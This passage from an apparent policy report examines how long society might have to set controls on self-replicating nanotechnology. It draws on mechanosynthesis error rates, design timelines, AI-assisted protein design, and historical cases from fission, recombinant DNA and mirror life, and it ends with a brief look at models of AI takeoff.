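One important unknown is whether mechanosynthesis works reliably at the temperatures at which living things exist. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas suggested that it might not. His calculations suggested that reactions for building diamond are extremely reliable at about 80 degrees above absolute zero, but that unwanted reactions might compete with them at room temperature. A single misplaced atom could ruin a copy, and a microscopic machine has little room for spare production lines or error-checking equipment. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced an appeal to pay for the study Freitas proposed, which he had budgeted at $30,000.

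A machine with 70 million atoms that cannot correct mistakes needs an error rate of about one in 100 million per atom to have an even chance of finishing a copy. Laboratory error rates are still far higher. Cowie and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms with a success rate of 84% to 97%, depending on the step. The chance of completing all four steps of their eight-atom structure was about 70%.

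Better tools can reduce errors. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) changed one atom in a molecular tool and used it to remove silicon atoms from a surface. It worked in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. However, 163 successes are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 2%, and showing a rate below one in 100 million would take about 300 million attempts without an error. Blue and colleagues also removed some stray atoms left by earlier steps, a simple form of error correction that would allow a higher error rate.

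An obvious next experiment is to repeat these reactions at room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero. If they fail there and nobody finds a substitute, free-living diamond replicators would be much less of a threat. Nanofactories could still refrigerate the small spaces where the chemistry takes place, so their fast phase would remain a danger.

If the reactions do work at room temperature, engineers would need to measure how long a machine takes to copy itself and how much heat it releases per kilogram. They could estimate both from individual reactions and components before anyone built a complete replicator. Researchers could test the defence even earlier by releasing harmless tracer particles, recording the smallest amount that monitors can distinguish from ordinary dust, and timing how long a response team takes to reach the source and remove the particles.

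## Whether the design work is done before the first machine

Copying speed and waste heat are properties of a single kind of machine, but a fast phase in nanotechnology needs a series of different machines, because a fabricator that can only copy itself is a long way from a nanofactory. On paper, Hall's series of ever larger replicators could be built in about eight days, but only if every design were ready almost from the start. The time left for control after the first fabricator is built therefore depends on how many of the later designs exist by then and how many of them work.

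### Two timelines

Hall's series reaches machines that copy themselves in milliseconds at about the 25th design, so engineers with one working fabricator would need 24 more designs. Suppose that each takes a time *d* to design and a time *b* to debug, and that building the whole series takes a time *C*. If the engineers finish one machine before they start on the next, the total is

$$t_{\text{total}} = 24\,(d + b) + C$$

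Design-ahead removes the design time, *d*, but only part of the debugging time, *b*, because nobody can test a machine before something exists that can build it. The table uses Hall's eight days for *C*. Its values for *d* and *b* are only illustrations.

| Designs when the first fabricator works | Design time per machine | Debugging per machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 24, with human designers | 3 months | 1 week | 6.5 years |
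| None of the 24, with automated design | 1 day | 1 week | 6.5 months |
| All finished but untested | none | 1 week | 6 months |
| All finished, with only small faults | none | 1 day | 1 month |
| All finished and right first time | none | none | 8 days |

Governments would have more than six years after the first fabricator if human designers started with nothing prepared, but at most six months if the designs were already finished. Automated design that started only after the first fabricator would shorten the fast phase almost as much as having all the designs ready. With either automated design or finished designs, debugging would take up nearly all the remaining time.

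Engineers could save some of the 6.5 years by designing the tenth machine while they debugged the third. But a fault in the third might force them to change all the later designs.

### The case for designing ahead

Freitas and Merkle thought it unlikely that anyone could build an assembler without first having a design. They wanted engineers to publish designs that nobody could yet build, so that others could work out what equipment construction would take and concentrate on the most helpful experiments. One well-developed proposal would also encourage rivals to produce better ones.

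Drexler's *Nanosystems* discusses two ways to plan such work. Scientists often choose their next experiment by what looks promising, interesting and fundable. Drexler compared this to "forward chaining" in computer science, and remarked that it can never fail if every destination counts as equally good. In backward chaining, engineers start from the goal and work back one step at a time until they reach something they can already do. For molecular manufacturing, each link in the chain would be a whole intermediate technology.

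Merkle doubted that anyone could directly build even the "simple" system he had designed. He compared it to the last base camp on a high mountain, which climbers can reach only from lower camps. The location of the last camp determines where the lower ones should be, so he thought designers had to start with the final system.

Much of the later work could also start early. Open Philanthropy's notes on its 2015 conversation with Drexler list four preparatory tasks: a design language and compiler, quantum-chemistry models of useful reactions, a "parts catalogue" of larger assemblies, and complete designs for products such as computers and solar cells. The compiler would turn a designer's description of a product into instructions for the machinery. If all four tasks were finished beforehand, the owner of the first nanofactory could begin making useful things almost at once.

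Computers would be an especially important early product because the first factory could make the hardware used to design its successors. Drexler estimated that nanofactories could cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by a factor of roughly a million. If so, *d* would fall during the fast phase even if engineers had prepared little beforehand.

Published designs would affect both ends of the window, bringing the first fabricator closer and shortening the period after it. But they would also show governments what equipment a laboratory would need, so inspectors could look for it.

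### What designers cannot settle on paper

Self-copying machines are awkward to design because engineers usually start by specifying what a machine has to make. A self-copying machine has to make itself, so the specification can't be exact until the design is complete. Hall concluded that the process must be somewhat improvised. In the same paper, he remarked that nobody had yet produced a detailed design for a physical replicator, half a century after the mathematician John von Neumann set out the idea.

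The intermediate machines may be harder to design in advance than the final ones. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Drexler had not written extensively about the transition from his early printer to a dry nanofactory. In solution, random motion delivers the building blocks and turns them until they fit. A dry factory has to do both jobs mechanically. Drexler suggested an intermediate machine that controls a molecule's position but leaves its orientation to random motion. He thought developers should rely on solvents for as long as possible. Hall's schedule requires a finished design for every intermediate stage.

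Designers also depend on simulation. The usual method for calculating how molecules react, density functional theory, calculates energies from the distribution of electrons. Its computing time rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so going from 200 atoms to the four million in Drexler's manipulator arm would multiply that time by about eight trillion. In practice, chemists apply the accurate method to the few atoms that react and a faster, less accurate one to everything around them.

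Even the accurate method makes errors that matter. Suppose that a tool can carry out either the intended reaction or an unwanted one, and that the energy barrier to the unwanted one is higher by Δ*E*. In a simple model, the share of attempts that go wrong is about

$$e^{-\Delta E / kT}$$

where *kT* is again the thermal energy. To keep errors to one in 100 million at room temperature, Δ*E* must be at least 0.48 electronvolts (a carbon–carbon bond has an energy of three to four). Errors of about 0.1 electronvolts are common in such calculations, and an error of that size would make the real failure rate about 50 times higher or lower than the prediction.

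A careful designer can allow for known inaccuracies in the calculations by using only reactions with a calculated margin of at least 0.6 electronvolts. Such wide margins are much of the reason to take design-ahead seriously for stiff materials, but they don't protect against reactions that nobody thought to calculate.

The recent work by Cowie and colleagues illustrates both points. To leave a pair of carbon atoms on the silicon surface, the bond between the pair and the tool has to break while the bond between the pair and the silicon holds. Calculations on small stand-in molecules put the strength of the tool's bond at 5.200 electronvolts and the silicon's at 5.139, so they gave no reason to expect a transfer. In the laboratory, however, it was usually the tool's bond that broke, and a fuller simulation of the whole movement agreed with the experiment. But the most crowded of the four building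 steps also produced the same unwanted structure more than once. Cowie and colleagues have two possible explanations but cannot yet choose between them.

### Failures that nobody sees

Yudkowsky had objected that Drexler assumed failures would be visible and have no side effects. Cowie and colleagues worked in conditions that made failures unusually easy to see. They brought the tool and the surface together repeatedly, each time up to 50 picometres closer, less than half the length of a carbon pair. They took an image after each increase in depth, and a change in the image showed that the tool had reacted.

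Of 351 attempts, 24 went wrong. In nine, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of leaving carbon there. This is a side effect in Yudkowsky's sense, because it leaves a reactive gap where a later molecule might bond. In another 11, the result was a one-off feature that the team could not trace to a specific reaction.

A fabricator that handled a million atoms per second could not take a picture after placing each one. Its owner might discover a mistake only when a finished part jammed, many operations later. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore more serious for a working factory than for the laboratory. It also supports a longer estimate for *b* in the early machines, which would have no reliable instruments of their own to find faults.

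Drexler accepted a similar point about medicine, telling Open Philanthropy that drug developers tend to have more success with trial and error than with designs from computational chemistry. He expected his soft printer to help by letting researchers customise a design and test it almost immediately. The printer could therefore make debugging much faster, but people would first have to debug the printer itself by slower means.

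### Molecular machines in 2026

The largest pattern that Cowie and colleagues made is an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. Such structures lasted for days to weeks. Nobody had reported the team's four-atom chains before, so mechanosynthesis has already made structures that ordinary surface chemistry has not.

It's still very far from a fabricator. Each tool molecule delivers one carbon pair, and then the operators move to a fresh one, so the process lacks the recharging step in the Nanofactory Collaboration's cycle. The tools come from ordinary chemical synthesis, and none of the structures built so far can place an atom. If placing each pair took ten minutes, building something with as many atoms as Drexler's arm would take 38 years, even with no mistakes. A general fabricator would need reusable tools and solid moving parts, and it would have to work many millions of times faster.

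Automation should speed up the experiments. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules to build materials. A system like this could repeat an operation day and night and collect the failure statistics that designers lack. The materials it builds, however, cannot build anything themselves.

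Researchers can make much larger objects on the soft route because the molecules assemble themselves. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) summarises a review of how DNA origami has developed from fixed shapes into structures that move or combine DNA with other materials. The review also reports major advances in computer-aided design. Stability, scale and manufacturing still limit the technique. A fabricator would also need to join molecules at chosen positions and eventually build with a material stiffer than DNA.

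Self-copying exists in two limited forms, but neither is a machine that could both copy itself and build a wide range of other machines. Hall called the machinery of living cells an apparent proof that self-replication is possible, but noted that cells can carry out far fewer kinds of reaction than he expected from mechanosynthesis. A bacterium cannot make a diamond gear, for example. Chemists have also made DNA structures that act as templates for copies of themselves, but people run the heating and cooling cycles and supply the finished pieces, much as the robot arm in Phase A of the NASA lunar plan receives all its parts.

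### What AI does to design time

Drexler regarded soft systems as easy to make but difficult to design, and AI has begun to make them easier to design. In November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which shows general-purpose models designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. Designers had previously relied on specialised biology models.

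In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to make. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%.

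All 322 designs had passed computer screening, but nearly nine in ten failed in the laboratory. If engineers built a machine with ten new parts all at once, and each part had an 11% chance of working, the chance that all ten would work would be less than one in a billion.

Engineers would test the parts separately, though, and many at a time. If each candidate has a probability *p* of working, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

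$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 10.9%, this is about 26 candidates. A laboratory that can test hundreds of proteins together could find a working version of most parts in one round, so the low success rate adds cost but little time. *b* depends more on how long a round takes and how many rounds a machine needs.

The average combines very different results for different targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report, lists 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes for the five targets. If the laboratory tested about the same number of designs for each, the success rate for the hardest target was under 2%, and engineers would need about 190 candidates for a 95% chance of at least one success. The most difficult part of a machine might therefore delay it long after the other parts were ready.

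OpenAI's models did much better at altering proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to the target. At that rate, three candidates are enough for a 95% chance that at least one binds. This suggests that the first machine of a new kind would take the most testing and that later variants would be quicker to develop. That would help with Phoenix's nanofactory series, whose roughly 60 machines use only two basic plans.

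Binding is also a modest requirement. oaoage notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety would still have to follow. A machine part would need to hold its shape under load and work alongside its neighbours for millions of cycles, which OpenAI did not test.

Cells can make almost any protein from a DNA sequence, so a protein designer can order hundreds of candidates and find out which ones work. Designs for hard machines can't be tested this way, because nobody can order a diamond bearing with atomic precision. AI can reduce design time on both routes, but for now it can speed up the cycle of design and testing only on the soft route. Faster simulations help the hard route less than they might seem to, because an AI model trained on known molecules may be wrong about structures unlike any in its training data, and there are few experiments to correct it.

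AI would most likely bring about the first machine on the soft route sooner, then speed up the design of everything after it. Both the slow and fast phases would be shorter. Physical testing would remain the main limit on speed until the new machines could do it themselves.

### Whether delay lets designs pile up

A rule that banned building machines but allowed design work could make the fast phase more abrupt. Freitas's proposed moratorium was such a rule for free-living replicators, because it exempted software simulations. Writers on AI have a similar worry about computing hardware that accumulates before anyone has the software to use it.

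Suppose a rule delays the first fabricator by ten years, and engineers use those years to complete all 24 designs in the table. The fast phase would then last six months instead of 6.5 years, but it would still end four years later than without the rule. People would gain ten years before the first machine and lose six years after it. The delay would help if they can agree on controls in advance, but it would hurt if they act only after seeing a working fabricator.

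So many designs might not accumulate. Someone has to pay for them, and a design for a machine that nobody can build has few buyers. In 2015, 23 years after *Nanosystems*, Drexler still listed the compiler and the parts catalogue as work to be done. Any designs that did accumulate would be untested, and might all fail at once. If the first real fabricator used a different chemistry from the one designers had assumed, they would have to revise every design that depended on the assumed chemistry.

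AI makes the stock of finished designs less important. In the table, having that stock saves only 24 days compared with automated design that takes one day per machine. Better design tools developed during a ten-year delay could therefore shorten the fast phase even if nobody stored any designs. A ban on designing would be hard to enforce because the work needs only computers, and it would achieve little once the tools were good enough.

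Restrictions on physical testing would slow the later machines more. They would be easier to apply to the hard route than to proteins, because the hard route currently needs specialised microscopes and extreme cold, while ordinary laboratories can make and test proteins.

Defenders could also use the delay to test their detectors and response teams, while an attacker could not test a weapon that only a nanofactory could make.

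## Whether people have used slow phases to set controls

Extra time before the first machine helps only if people act during it. Nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, mirror life and molecular nanotechnology all came with some early warning. For each, we can ask when people recognised the danger, who could act, what they did, and whether those measures lasted.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and free two more neutrons, each of those could break up another nucleus, and the release of energy would grow exponentially. Szilard patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

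In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. If each fission released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard, by then in New York, feared that Germany would use one to make a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists keep such results to themselves. In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the new neutrons at Columbia University, as did Enrico Fermi's group there, and both groups held back their papers. Joliot-Curie's team published that month anyway. In April it published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the Columbia groups published too.

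The attempt had lasted about ten weeks when a single refusal ended it. Only a few laboratories had to agree, but each would have had to give up credit for a major discovery and trust the others not to publish it first.

War made scientists more willing to withhold results. In 1940, at Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. By that summer, American journals were sending papers on uranium to a committee of physicists, who could ask authors to delay publication. German physicists tested graphite that was probably impure, judged it unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Fermi's silence may have hindered the German project, though it also had a low priority and little money.

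In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Phoenix warns that a secret nanotechnology programme could hire less prominent scientists. He assumes that governments have learned from this case that a halt in publication can reveal a secret programme.

Szilard's fear of a German bomb also led him to help start the American bomb project. He drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, about 70 scientists signed his petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it had no effect. A dozen physicists could have kept the secret in 1939, but by 1945 the government decided how the bomb would be used. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb in 1949.

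### The pile and its narrow margin

Controlling the reaction itself went much better. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team started the first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. A chain reaction grows exponentially if *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi let *k* reach about 1.0006. The reaction doubled roughly every two minutes until the team pushed the control rods back in, which contained cadmium to absorb neutrons.

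A doubling time of two minutes is surprisingly long for a pile like Fermi's, in which a neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. At a thousand generations per second, growth of 0.06% per generation would double the reaction rate every 1.2 seconds.

The reaction grew more slowly because some neutrons arrive late. When uranium-235 splits, more than 99% of the neutrons come out at once, but about 0.65% come from fragments that decay seconds or even a minute later. Their average delay is about 13 seconds, so the average time between generations, $\ell$, is

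$$\ell \approx 0.9935 \times 0.001 + 0.0065 \times 13 \approx 0.085 \text{ seconds}$$

and the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\ell \ln 2}{k-1} = \frac{0.085 \times 0.693}{0.0006} \approx 98 \text{ seconds}$$

This simple formula comes close to what Fermi's team saw. One neutron in about 150 makes the reaction some 85 times slower.

The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it can't grow without them. If *k* rises above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons (the ones that come out at once) can keep the reaction growing by themselves. Fermi raised *k* above 1 by less than a tenth of that margin. At a *k* of 1.01, the reaction would double about every fifth of a second, or 50 times in ten seconds, which is too fast for anyone to control by moving a rod by hand.

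He already knew about the margin because physicists in Washington had discovered delayed neutrons in early 1939. His team also measured the neutrons as it built the pile layer by layer, and predicted which layer would bring *k* to 1. They could therefore anticipate the fast phase and knew how far into it they could safely go.

The width of the margin is a physical property of the fuel, and for plutonium-239 it is about a third as wide as for uranium-235. The margin gives no protection in a bomb, because the designers want *k* far above 1 and the neutrons cause the next fission within about ten billionths of a second. Reactor operators can also exceed the margin by mistake. In 1961 someone pulled the central control rod of a small army reactor in Idaho too far out, and the power surge killed all three people there.

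Nothing in physics guarantees a similar margin for self-copying machines. The nearest counterpart is the small share of parts that an almost self-sufficient factory still has to buy. But the factory's owner can remove that limit by learning to make the parts, which isn't possible with the neutrons that uranium releases late in a reactor. Designers of nanofactories would have to build in the delay, and rivals could leave it out.

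Control rods also had no effect on who built the next reactor, or on what they did with the plutonium it made.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues objected and he put the experiment off. By 1973 other researchers had made the technique easy enough for many laboratories to use.

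In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines for everyone who received its grants. Companies complied voluntarily.

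The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in California, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew part of his funding. There were other breaches, but most researchers had good reasons to comply. They expected to resume their work soon, and few would fall behind by waiting because their competitors had stopped too, whereas Joliot-Curie in 1939 had no assurance that his competitors would stop.

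The guidelines did not bind governments that worked in secret. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but at about the same time the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier but excluded the kind of misuse that matters most for nanotechnology.

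Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to the experiments that the pause covered. The precautions may have worked, or the experiments may have been less dangerous than Berg's group feared. The second explanation is at least partly right. When researchers gave bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus to mice, they found hardly any infections. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret the pause.

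Even so, the method was sensible. Scientists began with strict rules, tested the danger under containment and loosened the rules as results came in. Collingridge would recommend much the same approach, which works if the tests themselves are safe.

### Mirror life

Mirror life may not allow such tests. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so mirror bacteria could cause untreatable infections and spread like an invasive species. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the first is 10 to 30 years away.

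Scientists first warned of the danger of mirror life in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Little followed for decades. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that in 2019 Open Philanthropy began to fund research that included the risks of mirror life. Public money was still supporting projects to create it that year, and the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such work.

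The first thorough assessment of mirror organisms appeared in *Science* in December 2024, written by 38 authors working in nine countries, including China and the United States. They urged that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary (quoted in WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that several prominent opponents of creating mirror organisms had once pursued that goal themselves.

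The warning seems to have changed what scientists do. A team of experts wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Researchers still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

Mirror bacteria appear to have few benefits, so people would give up little by not making them. Early in the nuclear age, by contrast, governments expected military advantage from fission, and some people hoped to use nuclear explosives for excavation. The main use of mirror bacteria would be to produce mirror molecules, and WHO thinks chemists could probably make enough of those without the bacteria. A state might still want mirror bacteria as a weapon, especially if its leaders believed they could control them.

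#### Where to draw the line

A ban on creating a mirror organism would not settle how close researchers may come to making one. According to slides from the National Academies, the 2024 authors' starting point was that work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells should continue, while governments consider rules for the technologies that lead towards mirror life. Some scientists want research to stop before anyone makes a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Others think a mirror ribosome would be a useful tool and still far from a living cell.

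Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that studies mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be drawn well short of the final danger, because even a small breach of a line drawn close to it would put the world at risk. An earlier line also stops more useful work. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, argues for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks. Narrow lines are easier to agree on and enforce, but they have to be in the right place.

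In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue for acting early mainly because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. They expect few reliable warning signs before then, so rules that adapt as evidence arrives would offer little protection. In the terms used for nanotechnology, the controllability window may close when the first self-copying mirror organism exists, however slowly its descendants spread.

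They also reject secrecy, because the materials and skills are available worldwide and hiding the work would create suspicion. They want the United States to share its risk assessments with China and to commit to never creating mirror life, even if it suspects someone else is trying. This is nearly the opposite of Drexler's plan for nanotechnology, in which a trustworthy group would develop the technology first and keep its lead. Drexler's group could use its machines to build defences, but having the first mirror bacterium would bring no similar advantage.

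#### Decisions up to late 2026

International bodies have mostly issued advice. In February 2026 WHO described a "window of opportunity", probably lasting at least a decade, before mirror life becomes possible. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends red lines and a dedicated global forum. In October, *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, which the Ethics Advice Mechanism wrote for the European Commission, said that now is the time to discuss stopping points.

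The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology, held in the spirit of Asilomar, produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

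The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is preparing more detailed recommendations on where to set limits and who should enforce them. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen. Funders and institute directors can keep a project from starting, so their involvement could matter even without a treaty.

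A treaty would be slow. One idea is to ban the research through the Biological Weapons Convention, but procedural deadlock prevented the group working to strengthen the convention from adopting a final substantive report in 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Another idea is to limit by law the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell, which individual countries could do without waiting for the rest.

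Some experts doubt that the danger is real. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is weak, and expects several common antibiotics to work against them. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural bacteria, and questions the value of raising the alarm so far in advance. Even if Perrin and Ellington are right, a ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice little, because the organisms have so few uses. Their doubts are a stronger argument against restricting earlier steps, because those restrictions could prevent valuable research.

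The restraint has held for two years, but nobody could have created a mirror organism in that time anyway. It will be harder to maintain if ordinary research makes the last steps easy. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report behind the 2024 warning predicted that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life by default if nobody raised serious concerns. Stopping projects that openly aim at mirror life does not stop most of that research.

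### Forty years of nanotechnology policy

Nanotechnology has had the longest slow phase of the four. The Foresight Institute began in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* was published, to study the consequences of such technologies before they arrived. Since then its supporters have produced voluntary guidelines, designs for safer factories and many proposals for international control. Governments have adopted no binding rules for nanofactories, and nobody has built a replicator that would test the guidelines.

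Official attention mostly went to making the technology work. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* lists four developments as reasons to take its warnings seriously: a call for experiments from the US National Research Council in 2006, a request from the Pentagon's research agency for tools that could build with nearly atomic precision, British grants for machines that assemble materials molecule by molecule, and a new technology roadmap. All four would bring the first fabricator closer without helping to control it.

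Forecasts of when molecular assemblers would arrive have done badly. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle thought it plausible that someone could develop one in one to two decades, and reported that most estimates ranged from one to four decades. Two decades passed without an assembler, though the four-decade estimates run until 2044.

The Center gathered more than 50 people from six continents to write eight scenarios. The one fixed rule was that nanofactories had to arrive by 2022. The Center stressed that the scenarios were not predictions, so they do not count as failed forecasts. But it also called a 15-year timetable "arguably optimistic" and "by no means outrageous", and expected the technology "relatively soon". The date made the exercise feel urgent, and the resulting policies assumed that nanofactories would exist by 2022, which did not happen.

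Later estimates are much more cautious. In 2022 Ben Snodin, who has a doctorate in a relevant field, guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 1 to 2% chance of arriving by 2040 if it was not preceded by transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Without that condition his estimate was 4 to 5%, which implies that much of the probability came from cases where transformative AI arrives first. He stressed that both estimates were rough and unstable.

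Snodin also guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that rate, the remaining 90% would take 315 years. If the technology is possible at all, his median date for it was 2110, which assumes that progress will speed up greatly. He expected a long period of development with clear warning signs, which supports Hall's view of the slow phase. But warning signs are of little use unless people watch for them, and he thought that in the previous five years at most the equivalent of one half-time person had worked on strategy for the technology within effective altruism, the movement he was writing for.

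The lack of rules may have been reasonable. In 2003 Treder wanted governments to start setting up a world administration, which might take twenty years. If they had, they would now have an expensive institution and no molecular nanotechnology for it to administer. Cheaper preparations, such as having a few people track experiments and listing the results that should trigger a government response, would have been easier to justify and would still be useful now.

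### Whether early alarm helped

The four cases do not suggest that a longer warning leads to better control:

| Case | First warning | First working example | Who had to cooperate | Cost of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 1933 | 1942 | A few laboratories, later governments at war | Scientific credit, then possible military defeat | Secrecy failed in 1939 and partly worked from 1940 |
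| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1972 | Biologists, most of them with public grants | A delay of months | Held in open research, but not in Soviet weapons laboratories |
| Mirror life | 1992 | None | Scientists and funders, eventually all governments | Small, unless rules cover earlier steps | No known projects, but no real test yet |
| Nanotechnology | 1986 | None | Unclear, since nobody can build a fabricator | Nothing so far | Voluntary guidelines that nobody has tested |

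Of the four cases, recombinant DNA has the best record of controls set during a slow phase. Biologists had about a year between Berg's postponed experiment and the first recombinant DNA. They were fairly few, many depended on the same funder, and they lost little by waiting. Four cases are too few to prove that these conditions determine whether people set controls in time, but they suggest that doing so would be hard for nanotechnology. A working fabricator would promise military and commercial advantages much like those that defeated restraint over fission.

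Early alarm about grey goo helped move nanotechnology designs toward fixed factories. The Foresight Institute considers the worry legitimate for the time, when the leading idea was a vat of free-floating assemblers. Years of study then showed that fixed factories would manufacture better and would remove the problem. The alarm may deserve only part of the credit, since engineers had reason to choose the factories for their efficiency alone.

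It also gave critics an easy target. In a published exchange in 2003, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, a leading supporter of the US nanotechnology programme, accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children. Scientists who wanted public money for ordinary nanotechnology had good reason to distance themselves from grey goo. The Foresight Institute itself later called unjustified alarmism irresponsible and counterproductive. But Smalley also thought the machines were chemically impossible, and that objection would have hurt Drexler's case even if nobody had mentioned grey goo.

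Missed dates probably did more lasting damage. Someone who heard in 2004 that assemblers might be 10 to 20 years away has reason to discount the next such warning. Warnings that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away could lose credibility in the same way. A warning tied to a laboratory result would stay credible longer, because it sets no date that can pass before the result appears. A National Academies workshop discussed how to govern the milestones on the way to mirror bacteria. For nanotechnology, one such milestone might be a reusable tool that places thousands of atoms without an error that needs correcting.

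Alarm can also start a race. In his warning to Roosevelt, Szilard recommended faster experiments and a secure supply of uranium because he believed Germany was already at work. In their strategy for the United States, Kalra and colleagues advise officials to avoid statements about mirror life that could prompt China to start a race.

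## How models of AI takeoff treat the slow phase

A warning tied to a laboratory result helps only if people know which results come shortly before the fast phase. Nanotechnology has produced no such results to study, but AI has produced many, and forecasters were modelling its slow phase before there was much to measure. Some of their models track the abilities of a single system and others track the world economy, so they differ widely on how long the slow phase lasts and what people would notice during it.

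### Early models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

*I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is "optimisation power", the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the effort each improvement takes. At first, people supply the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system begins to supply most of it, and is similar to the boundary between the slow and fast phases in nanotechnology.

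Suppose that after the crossover, effort grows in proportion to intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls by a fifth with each doubling, each doubling takes four-fifths as long as the one before. If it falls by half, each doubling takes half as long, as each copying does in Hall's Zeno's Factory. If recalcitrance rises, each doubling takes longer, and the takeoff could slow to ordinary progress.

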